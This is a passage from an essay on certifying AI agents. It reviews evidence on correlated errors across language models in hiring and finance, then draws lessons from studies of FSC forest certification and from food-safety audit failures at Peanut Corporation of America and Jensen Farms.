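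Newer models' errors overlap too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Employers could therefore diversify the market if some of them bought weaker software, but none has a reason to.

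Correlations between pairs of systems also understate the danger for someone facing many systems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered correctly. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, every model tested failed on 10.

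Inviting or rejecting an applicant is more like answering a multiple-choice question, so the mathematics result may overstate the risk in hiring. But models can still fail on the same items when the options are fixed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models sorted about 1,000 items into fixed categories, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

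Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, caution against reading too much into such figures, because two models may fail on the same questions only because those questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent correlation in two large datasets vanished, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the method counts the questions they miss as hard and hides the blind spot. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether difficulty or shared blind spots explained the correlation. Garg and Raghavan are questioning their own line of research, since Garg also worked on the 2025 study and Raghavan on the original model of monoculture.

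Every agent rejects the carer with a foreign qualification whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. If her CV is hard to read, switching vendors won't help, though having a person read it might. If the models learned the same prejudice from the same data, testing one popular model could expose the problem for many employers at once.

### Does monoculture cost anyone a job?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the main fear about monoculture rests on a mistake. If three people apply for two jobs, one ends up without work whether the employers use one algorithm or two. Even with one algorithm, the first employer hires its favorite and the second hires its favorite of those who remain, so the second can hire someone the first rejected. In the ten-employer example, if every post is filled, someone else gets each job the carer loses.

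They also point out that discrimination is easier to find and correct when one ranking produces the outcomes than when many interact. This is a good argument for certifying vendors, because one test and one repair can help applicants at every employer that uses the product. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers hired the best-rated people when they used the newest models, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of models picked at random. Applicants who were hired also got jobs they liked better when all employers used one model, because the favored applicants had several offers to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which models a hiring market, also suggests that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare.

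These arguments seem right about unemployment as a whole but are less informative about who is unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan agree that different people may lose out under a shared algorithm, and the carer in the example is better than some of those hired ahead of her. They doubt that the same people would lose out year after year, because a decent algorithm would take new experience into account. But pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and a person who is out of work gains little new experience for the software to consider. Nobody has yet shown with data whether this leads to long-term exclusion.

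### Banks that share a provider

In finance, companies are less able to ignore a failure that hits all of them. If one bank's payment system goes down, its customers can use a card from another bank, but if ten banks' agents run on the same provider's model, one fault can disable the other banks' systems too. Each bank has good reason to buy protection against its own outage, but not against being unavailable when another bank's customers need it. Shared software can also make banks act alike even when it works as designed, for example by advising all of them to sell the same bonds on the same afternoon.

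In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on a draft of 12 sound practices for individual institutions using AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The Board warned in the draft that correlated use of AI could "exacerbate market stress, liquidity crunches, and asset price vulnerabilities". The Cyber Risk Institute, a financial-industry nonprofit, quoted this warning in its reply and observed that practices adopted one institution at a time may not fully address such risks. On August 31 the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. The guidance released in October still consists of 12 practices for institutions, according to Lai (2026) in *FSB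 releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*.

Using different models may not prevent herding. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The figures therefore overstate the effect of the models' shared training. Whatever the cause, banks that sell because of a shared mistake still sell at the same time.

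AIUC proposed that institutions and authorities track how many firms or business lines use the same model, agent platform or data source, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a wrong action. Certifiers could collect some of this information, since they already examine which model an agent runs on. But a certifier can't order a bank to switch providers, and a bank has no duty to tell a certifier about its uncertified systems. Supervisors can usually demand such information from the banks they oversee, so they are better suited to do the tracking, with certificates as one source of evidence.

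Certifiers can also be a common point of failure. The arithmetic behind the ten rejections also explains AIUC's warning about "correlated false confidence." Suppose ten vendors build on a model with a hidden flaw, and each vendor's auditor has an 80% chance of finding it. If the auditors work independently and share what they find, the chance that they all miss it is about one in ten million. If they all run the same tests, it is one in five, and buyers see ten clean certificates. Using AI models to grade the tests could add to the overlap. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) paired 15 open models as checkers. With one method of reading the models' judgments, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed-family pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Reading the models' internal signals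 instead of their written answers cut the overall share of false claims that both models accepted from about 13% to 9%, entirely because the readings were more accurate. A certifier would therefore probably gain more from a better checker than from adding one made by another company.

### Jobs lost a few at a time

Other losses can occur without any error. Suppose 1,000 companies each buy a certified agent that does routine office work well, and each hires one fewer trainee. An auditor would find nothing wrong at any of the companies, yet 1,000 young people would have to look for work elsewhere. Each company might also count on others to train the experienced staff it will need later.

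The evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (*Generative AI*, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

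These findings are partly compatible because the researchers measured different things. A company can stop recruiting juniors for years before its total headcount falls. But a gap between occupations measures AI's effect only if nothing else affected the exposed occupations at the same time, and the Canadian figures suggest something else was also reducing youth hiring. The studies justify watching young workers closely, but they don't yet show how much of the decline is due to AI.

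Certification is the wrong tool here even if AI turns out to be the main cause. An auditor can check whether an agent does its work properly, but the better it does the work, the fewer trainees a company may need. A standard that limited how many people an agent could replace would set employment policy through a private contract, and vendors could avoid it by not seeking the certificate. AI also brings gains, such as cheaper services and new kinds of work, but these go largely to other people. Auditors lack the national statistics needed to weigh the gains against the losses and the tax revenue needed to pay for training or income support.

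## Forestry: what field measurements of certified forests found

AI certificates are too new for researchers to have measured whether they reduce harm to outsiders. Forest certificates have existed for about thirty years, and satellites photograph both certified and uncertified forests, so researchers can compare the two. The leading forest standard is also a favorable test for private regulation, because wildlife conservation groups and people who live in forests helped write it.

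### A standard that outsiders helped write

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a treaty against tropical deforestation. Conservation groups responded a year later by starting the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a nonprofit that would work through the market instead, as Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) recount in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* The FSC sets the rules, and independent certifiers inspect forests. Wood from a forest that passes can be sold with the FSC label for five years, subject to annual inspections.

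Few forest owners would have paid for certification without customers who wanted the label, so activists targeted large retailers. After protests by the Rainforest Action Network, Home Depot promised in 1999 to give preference to certified wood. A chain that large can pass the demand through its suppliers to sawmills and forests. Auld (2012), in *Emerging Private Governance*, cites research on how American foundations organized and funded such campaigns. Meidinger (2000), in *Incorporation of "Private" Environmental Certification Systems in Formal Legal Systems*, reports that company officials often said they had "no real choice" about environmental certification, even though no law required it.

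Meidinger also describes how FSC's general assembly divides votes equally among economic, environmental and social chambers, and within each chamber equally between members from richer and poorer countries. Economic interests in rich countries therefore control only a sixth of the votes.

FSC's ten principles cover workers' rights, relations with local communities and the rights of Indigenous peoples, as well as wildlife and logging methods. A company must identify the Indigenous peoples affected by its logging, respect their customary rights and obtain their consent before logging. It must also have a way to resolve grievances. AIUC-1 has no comparable protections for job applicants. An AI standards body built like FSC would give a third of its votes to groups such as tenants' associations and unions.

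Even strict rules depend on how certifiers apply them. Meidinger notes that FSC's certifiers use a great deal of judgment and that, by 2000, environmental certification systems in general had rarely imposed sanctions.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose that forests near roads lose 1% of their trees each year and remote forests lose 0.2%, whether or not they are certified. If only remote forests apply for certificates, the certified forests will lose a much smaller share of their trees than the rest, even though certification changed nothing. Researchers call this selection bias. It is likely in forestry because certification costs less for well-run forests, which need few changes to pass.

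In Blackman and colleagues' Mexican data, certified forests averaged about 19,200 hectares, against 3,200 for forests that never held a certificate. They also tended to be in places with fewer people, where forest is usually less likely to be cleared.

Matching reduces the problem. Researchers pair each certified forest with uncertified ones that have similar traits, such as size, location and terrain, and discard the other uncertified forests. But they can match only on traits they can measure, and maps don't show how conscientious a manager is. So they also compare each certified forest before and after certification, which removes the effect of traits that stay the same. Subtracting the change in the matched forests over the same years removes the effect of events that hit both groups, such as a fall in timber prices. Satellite images make this possible because they show past clearing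 in forests that nobody was studying at the time.

Blackman and colleagues found that earlier studies that ignored selection into certification generally reached more optimistic conclusions about its effects. Anyone who compares certified with uncertified AI vendors will have the same problem, since the most careful vendors have the least to fix before an audit.

### What the satellites showed

Blackman and colleagues studied 64 Mexican forests that were FSC-certified at some point and matched them with similar ones from a pool of 2,946 that never were. They tracked clearing from 2001 to 2012 using images with a resolution of 30 meters. The forests in the matched sample lost about 0.11% of their area a year. Certified forests appeared to lose slightly more than they would have without certification, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The journal version, Blackman, Goff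 and Rivera Planter (2018), reached the same conclusion.

The margin of error in the matched comparison runs from roughly a quarter less clearing to roughly four-fifths more, so certification probably didn't halve deforestation in these forests, but it could have reduced it somewhat. It also had little clearing to prevent, because the early promoters in Mexico sought out forests that were already well managed. Blackman and two other researchers examined more than 1,000 corrections that certifiers had demanded from 35 Mexican forests. Most concerned minor procedures, and social and legal matters came up more often than environmental ones. But a study of 129 certified forests in 21 countries found that most corrections required changes on the ground, so Mexico may be unusual.

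Blackman and colleagues also saw clearing rise in the fourth year after certification and drop sharply in the fifth, just before the renewal audit. The pattern wasn't statistically significant, but it may mean that managers cleared land before the auditors came.

The results from Indonesia look better. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared 67 villages that overlapped certified logging concessions (areas the state lets a company log) in Kalimantan with 33 similar villages in uncertified ones. They calculated how much less forest each village lost between 2006 and 2008, after most of the certificates began, than between 2000 and 2006. On this measure, loss fell by 20 percentage points in the certified villages and by 15 in the others, so they credited certification with the 5-point difference.

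That estimate is fragile. Its margin of error runs from just below zero to about 11 points. The calculation also compares a six-year period with a two-year one. A village that lost a steady 1 point of forest cover a year would lose 6 points in the first period and 2 in the second, so it would appear to improve by 4 points even though its rate of loss had not changed. Faster steady loss would look like an even greater improvement. Miteva and colleagues report that forests in certified concessions recovered faster after 2006, so the benefit may be real, but its size is doubtful. They also found that certified villages gained more gaps inside the forest, about 4 square kilometers per village, probably from selective logging.

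Four Congo Basin countries (Cameroon, Gabon, the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic) already legally require logging companies to have a management plan, as a certificate would. The plan divides a concession into areas to log in turn and areas to leave alone. In *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation*, Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues (2020) compared concessions that had an approved plan with similar ones that didn't, correcting for differences in deforestation during the 1990s. Between 2000 and 2010, deforestation was 74% lower in the concessions with plans. They think this was because companies returned less often to areas they had already logged and closed old roads that farmers and illegal loggers would have used.

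However, another team found more deforestation in six concessions with such plans in the Republic of Congo than in similar ones without, and linked it to higher timber production for foreign markets. Governments were also slow to enforce the requirement. Companies had three years to submit a plan, but approval came on average nine years after the logging permit.

Companies in these countries need an approved plan before they can seek FSC certification. Tritsch and colleagues say FSC's main environmental contribution there is making sure companies carry out their plans, because government inspectors are few. A researcher comparing certified concessions with ones without a plan would therefore credit the label with some of the law's effect.

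Measured effects elsewhere are mostly small. *Impacts of certification, uncertified concessions, and protected areas on forest loss* (Panlasigui, Rico-Straffon and colleagues, 2018) found little forest loss in Cameroon from 2000 to 2013 under any kind of management, which left little for certification to prevent. Tritsch and colleagues report from earlier work that certification reduced deforestation in Chile, but by less than 0.1% in Cameroon and Peru. *Logging Concessions, Certification & Protected Areas in the Peruvian Amazon* (Rico-Straffon, Panlasigui and colleagues, 2018) found that protected areas in Peru reduced tree loss, while logging concessions had no effect on average. *When do extraction rights help forests?* (Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still described the estimates for concessions and certification as sparse and mixed.

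### Elephants, gorillas and firewood

A forest can look intact from above after hunters have emptied it of animals. Logging roads let hunters into places that were hard to reach before, and workers who move to the concession want meat. FSC-certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, provide other meat for workers to buy and send out rangers.

In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Nature, 2024), Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues tested whether certification helps large mammals. They paired seven certified concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven uncertified ones nearby, choosing sections with similar terrain and similar distances to roads, rivers and villages. Cameras at 474 places took almost 1.3 million photographs and recorded 55 mammal species.

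| Animals | How much more often cameras recorded them in certified concessions |
|---|---|
| All mammals | 1.5 times |
| Over 100 kg | 2.7 times |
| 30–100 kg | 2.5 times |
| 10–30 kg | 3.5 times |
| Under 10 kg | No difference |
| Forest elephants | 2.5 times |

Hunters prefer large animals, which also breed slowly, so less hunting would produce this pattern by weight. The team also found signs of hunting at fewer camera sites in certified concessions. These findings are the best evidence that FSC's label is associated with less harm to wildlife, which no timber buyer owns.

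Zwerts and colleagues photographed the animals only after certification. Pairing certified forests with uncertified ones rules out many differences in location, but a company that already kept hunters out would have found it easier to get a certificate. The cameras also can't distinguish a larger number of animals from animals that move around more, though Zwerts and colleagues doubt that movement alone explains such consistent differences. They suggest that elephants may choose to live in certified concessions because these are safer. If so, some of the gain in certified forests would be a loss elsewhere, and comparing the two would overstate the total benefit. One certified company refused to let the team in. WWF's Dutch and German branches and a program that promotes certified logging helped pay for the research, according to Utrecht University's record of the article.

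People living in certified concessions may also have benefited. In the Indonesian villages Miteva and colleagues studied, the share that relied mainly on firewood fell by 33 percentage points relative to matched villages, and the share with respiratory infections fell by 32 points. Villages in certified concessions also had slightly fewer malnourished people. However, only four companies held certificates, so one generous employer could account for much of this, and village leaders supplied the data.

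A furniture chain's customers are unlikely to hear about firewood in Kalimantan, so a buyer that cared only about its own losses would have had no reason to ask for these improvements. FSC's rules on community relations could explain them, because a company must meet the social rules to get the label for its wood. Some researchers reviewed by Grabs and colleagues expect learning when companies and critics work together, which could also explain the improvements.

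None of these studies measured whether companies obtained the consent of Indigenous peoples. In Mexico, communities owned more than nine in ten of the certified forests, so the people living there were often the owners.

### Certified forests and disappearing forests

By 2019, certifiers had approved about 426 million hectares, a tenth of the world's forests. Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer (2026), in *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection*, mapped tree cover loss from 2013 to 2023 and the certified area in 2023. The table lists the three regions that lost the most tree cover to causes other than fire. PEFC, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, is FSC's main rival, and some forests hold both certificates.

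| Region | Tree cover lost to causes other than fire, 2013–2023 (million hectares) | FSC-certified forest, 2023 (million hectares) | PEFC-certified forest, 2023 (million hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South America | 44.5 | 16.2 | Under 21 |
| South-eastern Asia | 31.9 | Under 16.2 | Under 21 |
| North America | 26.5 | 60.1 | 163.7 |

More than half of PEFC-certified forest is in North America. Much of the clearing in tropical countries makes way for farms, and a rancher who burns forest for pasture gains nothing from a timber label. Auld notes that forest certification is better suited to limiting damage in forests that companies log than to stopping others from clearing forest. Certification is also more common among large companies in places where governments already set and enforce high standards.

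Taylor and colleagues found no sign that countries with more certified forest lost less tree cover, after allowing for differences in income, population and wood production. This is weak evidence against certification, because their measure counts a forest as lost when loggers cut it, even if it is replanted, and improvement in a small certified area may not show up in a national total. Using the same method, they also found no benefit from protected areas, although they cite research estimating that these areas prevented about 30% of the loss that would otherwise have happened inside them.

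### Rival labels

*How Private Programs Have Developed to Certify Social and Environmental Standards* (Auld, 2015) counts five certification programs in coffee, six in fisheries and only two in forestry. Timber companies and landowners responded to FSC by creating their own schemes, many of which PEFC now endorses. Between 2013 and 2023, PEFC's certified area rose from 262 million to 300 million hectares, while FSC's fell, mainly because FSC suspended its certificates in Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine.

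Several studies that Auld cites found that programs run by businesses have less strict requirements, so a retailer criticized by activists could respond by adopting a less strict label. But one study found that industry-backed forest schemes tightened their rules when critics compared them with FSC's, whereas research on other products, including coffee, found that competition between labels lowered standards. In forestry, the stricter label may therefore have improved the weaker ones even where it failed to replace them.

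A stricter standard does not guarantee better results either. Blackman and colleagues cite a Swedish study that found neither label reduced violations of the rules protecting the most valuable habitats.

### What the campaigns achieved

The earlier arithmetic implies that buyers will protect outsiders where campaigns threaten their sales. Campaigners did get large retailers to demand a label whose rules cover people with no say in the timber trade. It is harder to tell whether that demand changed the forests, because none of these studies measured how much pressure each buyer faced.

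Mexico offers a rough test of buyer pressure. Forest owners in the north sought certificates mainly to sell in Europe, while government agencies in the south promoted and subsidized certification. If pressure from foreign buyers worked better than government support, certification should have reduced clearing more in the north. Blackman and colleagues analyzed the regions separately and detected no effect in either, but each had so few certified forests that they could have missed a modest effect.

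The evidence on mammals fits the prediction better, since campaigners talk about elephants and gorillas and retailers' customers care about them. But hunting also harms large animals most, so protection against hunters would produce the same result without any campaign. At most, the forestry record supports a limited version of the prediction. Campaigns can get protections for outsiders written into a standard, which may then reduce harms that the certified company can control, for example by limiting hunters' access. They do little about harm caused by people who sell nothing to the retailers. The same limit would apply to AI. A campaign against biased hiring software could reach vendors through well-known employers, but a similar campaign could not reach criminals who clone voices.

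### A law that uses certificates as evidence

The European Union's Deforestation Regulation of 2023 takes a different approach. It covers wood, cattle, soy, palm oil, cocoa, coffee and rubber, so it reaches farming as well as logging. Companies may sell these goods, and many products made from them, in the EU only if the goods were produced legally and on land not deforested after 2020. The company that first puts the goods on the market must record where they were grown or harvested, assess the risk and file a statement.

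A certificate can help with the risk assessment, but it doesn't prove compliance. An importer of FSC-certified timber is still responsible if the wood came from newly cleared land. This rule makes sense given the field studies, because a certificate gives some evidence of how a company manages its forest but too little about deforestation to replace a direct check. Importers can check the land with satellite images like those Blackman and colleagues used.

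The law also doesn't depend on a campaign or on a buyer's interest, although a producer can still avoid it by selling outside the EU. Lawmakers have postponed its start because companies and governments weren't ready. Under a December 2025 amendment, it applies to large and medium-sized companies from December 30, 2026 and to most of the smallest ones from June 30, 2027.

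## Food safety: what outbreaks at certified plants showed

A supermarket has more reason to keep salmonella out of its peanut butter than a furniture chain has to protect gorillas, because salmonella could poison the supermarket's own customers. If buyers' demands protect anyone besides the buyers, we would expect them to do so in food.

### How supermarkets came to write food rules

Private food standards grew out of a change in British law, according to Henson's *Lessons from Private Food Safety Standards as a Governance Mechanism*, a background paper for the World Bank. After several food scandals in the late 1980s, Britain introduced a "due diligence" defense in 1990. A retailer that sold unsafe food could defend itself by showing that it had actively checked the food, even if another company had made it. Supermarkets could no longer rely on a supplier's word, so they sent their own inspectors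 into suppliers' factories.

Inspecting every supplier was expensive for retailers and slowed switching to new ones. Retailers also had little reason to compete over safety, because advertising safer chicken might only make shoppers nervous about chicken. So they wrote shared standards and had independent auditors check suppliers against them. The British Retail Consortium's standard, now called BRCGS, dates from 1998, according to *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*. Around the same time, retailers from several European countries developed a standard for farms, now called GLOBALG.A.P. Suppliers with several big customers still needed several certificates, so the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) began comparing the standards and recognizing those it judged equivalent. Five or six standards now cover most of the world's more than 100,000 certified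 food factories.

This is a mature form of buyer-driven certification, and it rests on strict public law. The private standards start from food regulations and the guidelines of Codex Alimentarius, an intergovernmental body. Some go further, for example by allowing less pesticide residue. Henson finds few if any cases of such standards developing where regulation was weak. He also concludes that they spread because they gave retailers the protection they wanted at lower cost, not because they were better at making food safe.

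In the earlier arithmetic, a buyer paid for a control because it made harm less likely. Under the due diligence defense, a certificate can also lower the pass-through share, the part of customers' losses that the buyer bears. Suppose an outbreak has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost customers $10 million. A supermarket with no evidence of care would bear 40% of that loss, and one with a file of good audits would bear 10%. The file is then worth $30,000 a year to the supermarket even if it prevents no illness. Shoppers may also be more lenient, since Henson cites evidence that they forgive a food company they believe did all it could.

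### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) processed several million pounds of peanuts a month in Blakely, Georgia, for companies such as Kellogg. Kellogg required an annual audit, but the plant hired and paid the auditor. In 2007 Eugene Hatfield of the American Institute of Baking (AIB), a large auditing firm, asked the plant's managers for the work. *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009), a New York Times investigation reposted by the law firm Marler Clark, reconstructs Hatfield's March 2008 visit.

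The plant's managers knew the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to inspect the whole plant, and when he asked for longer, the company agreed to pay for extra time only in future audits. The audit did not require him to test for salmonella. He checked that the plant had a system for testing its products but did not ask to see the results. He rated the plant "superior", although the company's own records showed salmonella as far back as June 2007.

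AIB's president defended the audit in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009), saying that Hatfield had extensive experience in the peanut industry and that the audit had raised concerns about mold, maintenance and possible cross-contamination. But Hatfield wrote after the outbreak that he had never thought salmonella would survive in peanut butter. The president also quoted a former manager, who said that workers thoroughly sanitized the plant only before the annual audit and that it was a mess again within weeks. Kellogg said it expected its auditors to review test results, according to the trade site Perishable Pundit. Kellogg had also received written results from PCA that showed no salmonella.

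Other inspectors missed the danger too. State inspectors found only minor problems, and in April 2008 the auditing firm NSF gave the plant 91 out of 100, which it later described as a low score for its audits. According to PCA's lawyers, the insurer AIG paid for the NSF audit and then sold PCA a policy covering the cost of recalls. AIG had its own money at risk, which AIUC's founders count on to make insurers careful, but a recall policy doesn't pay customers' medical bills.

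Nestlé's auditors had done better. In 2002 they found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for hazards such as salmonella at the Blakely plant. They found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé refused to buy from the company, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). Nestlé and Kellogg both had famous brands to protect, so a strong incentive didn't guarantee a careful check. Kellogg's chief executive told Congress that annual federal inspections of high-risk plants would serve everyone better than each company repeating the work.

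At least 714 people in 46 states had confirmed infections, according to Marler Clark's *Settlements Approved for Victims of Peanut Butter Salmonella Outbreak*. Nine are believed to have died, and an estimated 22,500 people fell ill, including unreported cases.

PCA filed for bankruptcy in February 2009. The next year a federal judge recommended a $12 million settlement for the victims (Bottemiller, 2010, *$12 Million Settlement Recommended in Peanut Case*). A victims' lawyer said that Kellogg had also made a substantial contribution (Food Safety News, 2010, *After another strange twist is removed, PCA payments OK'd*), so the buyer bore some of the customers' loss. The dispute over the liability of the auditor, AIB, lasted much longer. One victim filed a proposed class action against AIB in 2009, and in November 2015 AIB was still asking the court to dismiss it because he had not taken part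 in PCA's settlement (Law360, *Fitzer v. American Institute of Baking, Inc. et al*).

### Jensen Farms

Brothers Eric and Ryan Jensen grew and packed cantaloupes on a family farm in Colorado. Their large retail customers required audits, and one retailer gave the farm's distributor, Frontera, a list of about ten acceptable auditors. The farm chose Primus Labs from the list, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012). Growers commonly pay for such audits themselves (Lytton 2019, *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence*).

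Primus passed the job to a subcontractor, whose president, Jerry Walzel, scored the packing plant 95% in August 2010. The Jensens asked him how to improve. By their account, he said their cooling machine, which reused its water, was a possible source of contamination. Walzel told investigators he didn't remember whether he had given advice. The farm replaced the machine with secondhand equipment built for potatoes and stopped adding chlorine to the water.

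On July 25, 2011, another auditor from the subcontractor spent about four hours at the plant and scored it 96%, or "superior". He wrote on the front page that the wash water contained no antimicrobial solution, but he deducted no points for it. Primus deducted points only for breaches of regulations, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published only guidance on melons. Walzel told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions" and "regulations are law". When the FDA inspected the plant in September, 13 of its 39 samples contained listeria, a bacterium that is especially dangerous to old people and pregnant women. The agency considered the unchlorinated water and the potato equipment probable causes.

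The auditor had therefore noticed one of the probable causes, but the scoring rules required him to ignore it. Similarly, an auditor could note that nobody compares an AI hiring agent's rejection rates between groups, and the vendor could still earn AIUC-1 because that check is optional.

From 2008 to 2010, between 97.5% and 98.7% of Primus's audits each year ended in a pass. Its president said the audits checked clients against baseline industry standards and weren't meant to push them toward better ones. Frontera's executives couldn't recall a buyer ever asking a grower that had passed to fix something.

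In the final count, 147 people in 28 states fell ill, 33 died and one had a miscarriage, according to the CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2011). The Jensens pleaded guilty to misdemeanors and received five years' probation, and the farm went bankrupt.

Victims then sued Primus, and courts disagreed about whether an auditor owes any duty to the people who eat the food. FoodNavigator's *Food safety audit firms may be held liable for consumer injuries* (2014) reports that a Louisiana court found no duty. The court reasoned that the audits weren't intended to benefit consumers, that no consumer had relied on them, and that Primus couldn't make the farm follow its advice. Most courts let the cases proceed. In *Dechow v. Frontera Produce LTD et al* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana applied a general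 rule of American accident law. When a company agrees to do work it should know is necessary to protect other people, it must do that work with reasonable care. In *Three Years Since People Died from Cantaloupe*, Marler, who represented many of the victims, counted nine courts for the victims on the question of duty and three against.

No trial tested whether the audit was negligent. In February 2015 Primus, Frontera and the supermarket chain Kroger settled the vast majority of the claims, according to The Produce News' *Claims settled in 2011 Listeria outbreak*. The terms are confidential. A claims administrator in the farm's bankruptcy had valued 61 of the claims at $45.6 million. Insurers for the farm and two other companies paid out nearly $4 million, according to Natural Products Insider, less than a tenth of that value. Marler put the remaining coverage on Primus's policy at about $2.5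 million. The retailers' settlements raised the victims' total by an unknown amount, but neither the farm nor its auditor could have paid for the harm, which is another case of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

Lytton argues that making auditors liable for negligence would make their audits more rigorous. The rule applied in Indiana would only partly do this for AI auditors, because it covers only physical harm. It might help a home-care client whose carer gave the wrong medication, but it would not cover a rejected job applicant's lost wages.

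### Do certified plants do better?

In January 2012, Democrats on the House committee pointed out that private auditors had also given an egg producer high ratings shortly before an outbreak in 2010, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012). These cases show that a good score doesn't guarantee safe food. They can't show whether certification helps, because they leave out the plants that caused no outbreak.

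Suppose 900 of 1,000 plants are certified, and certification halves the yearly chance of an outbreak from 2% to 1%. On average, certified plants will have nine outbreaks a year and uncertified plants two. Journalists would find that nine of every eleven outbreaks happened at certified plants, even though certification had prevented nine more.

Comparing official inspections or tests at certified and uncertified plants gives better evidence of whether certification improves food safety. In the Netherlands, businesses with private certificates did better in government inspections between 2015 and 2020 than those without, according to *Study examines impact of FSMS on compliance with food safety rules* (Food Safety News, 2022). The data covered about 7,200 inspections of certified businesses and 12,900 of uncertified ones. On average, a quarter of food firms faced regulatory action. Another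 paper described in the article found better compliance at bakeries with a private system. Dairies complied well with or without one, so certification had little to improve.

Tests for bacteria measure food safety more directly than paperwork does. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service compared government test results from 592 raw poultry plants with the plants' certificates under three GFSI-recognized standards. Certified products generally had lower detection rates for salmonella and campylobacter. For salmonella in raw chicken, the gap was about 3 percentage points, which matters because millions of people handle the product.

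*Motivations for Voluntary Participation in the Food Sanitation and Safety Management System* (Chen and Lien, 2025) reports that auditors in Taiwan recorded significantly fewer faults at recertified businesses between 2016 and 2023. This is weaker evidence because the records come from the certification system. Businesses may have become cleaner or just better at preparing for an audit.

Selection bias could distort all of these comparisons, as it can in forest studies. Large, well-run plants can afford certificates more easily, and their customers may check on them directly, as Costco and Kraft do with their own inspections and tests. A food company may also seek a certificate because of a recent recall, which would make certified companies look worse than they are. Certified plants seem to be somewhat cleaner, and certification probably accounts for part of the difference.

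The PCA and Jensen audits may also understate what good certification can do. Both auditors used their own firms' scoring schemes, which may not be as strict as the standards in the Dutch and American comparisons. In The Regulatory Review, Lytton contrasts PCA's audit with the safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, which appears on more than 20,000 types of product. The laboratory inspects factories at least four times a year, far more often than most government programs. AIUC's quarterly tests match that minimum and examine the product itself, whereas neither PCA's nor Jensen's auditor tested for bacteria.

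### Workers, small growers and local markets

Workers appear in the Jensen audit mainly as possible sources of contamination. The auditor marked the farm down for having no hot water at the hand-washing stations and for not checking employees' backgrounds. Underpaying pickers would not have made the melons unsafe for a retailer's customers.

Workers do benefit where their interests overlap with shoppers'. Henson cites studies that found better health where private standards led to more careful use of farm chemicals. A rule that limits pesticide on green beans can also reduce how much the person spraying them breathes in.

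Small growers can lose their customers because exporters may prefer to buy from a few large farms, which cost less to certify and monitor than hundreds of small ones. Some studies found that high certification costs drove smallholders out of export markets, while others found that those who stayed received higher or steadier prices and became more productive. Poor farmers in exporting countries have little say in either outcome, since retailers in rich countries choose the standards.

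Where private standards exist in poorer countries, they mostly govern food for export, so people who shop at local markets there gain less from them. A farm may wash its export beans carefully and sell the rest under weak local rules. Expertise can spread from certified farms to others, but foreign supermarkets have no reason to pay for that.

### What public law added

Public officials, not auditors or retailers, traced the listeria to its source. On September 2, 2011, Colorado's health department told the CDC, the federal disease agency, about seven patients who had eaten cantaloupe before falling ill. Investigators compared what patients had eaten and followed the fruit back through the supply chain, and FDA inspectors were at the packing plant on September 10. According to the FDA, bacteria from the farm had genetic patterns that matched those of bacteria from patients.

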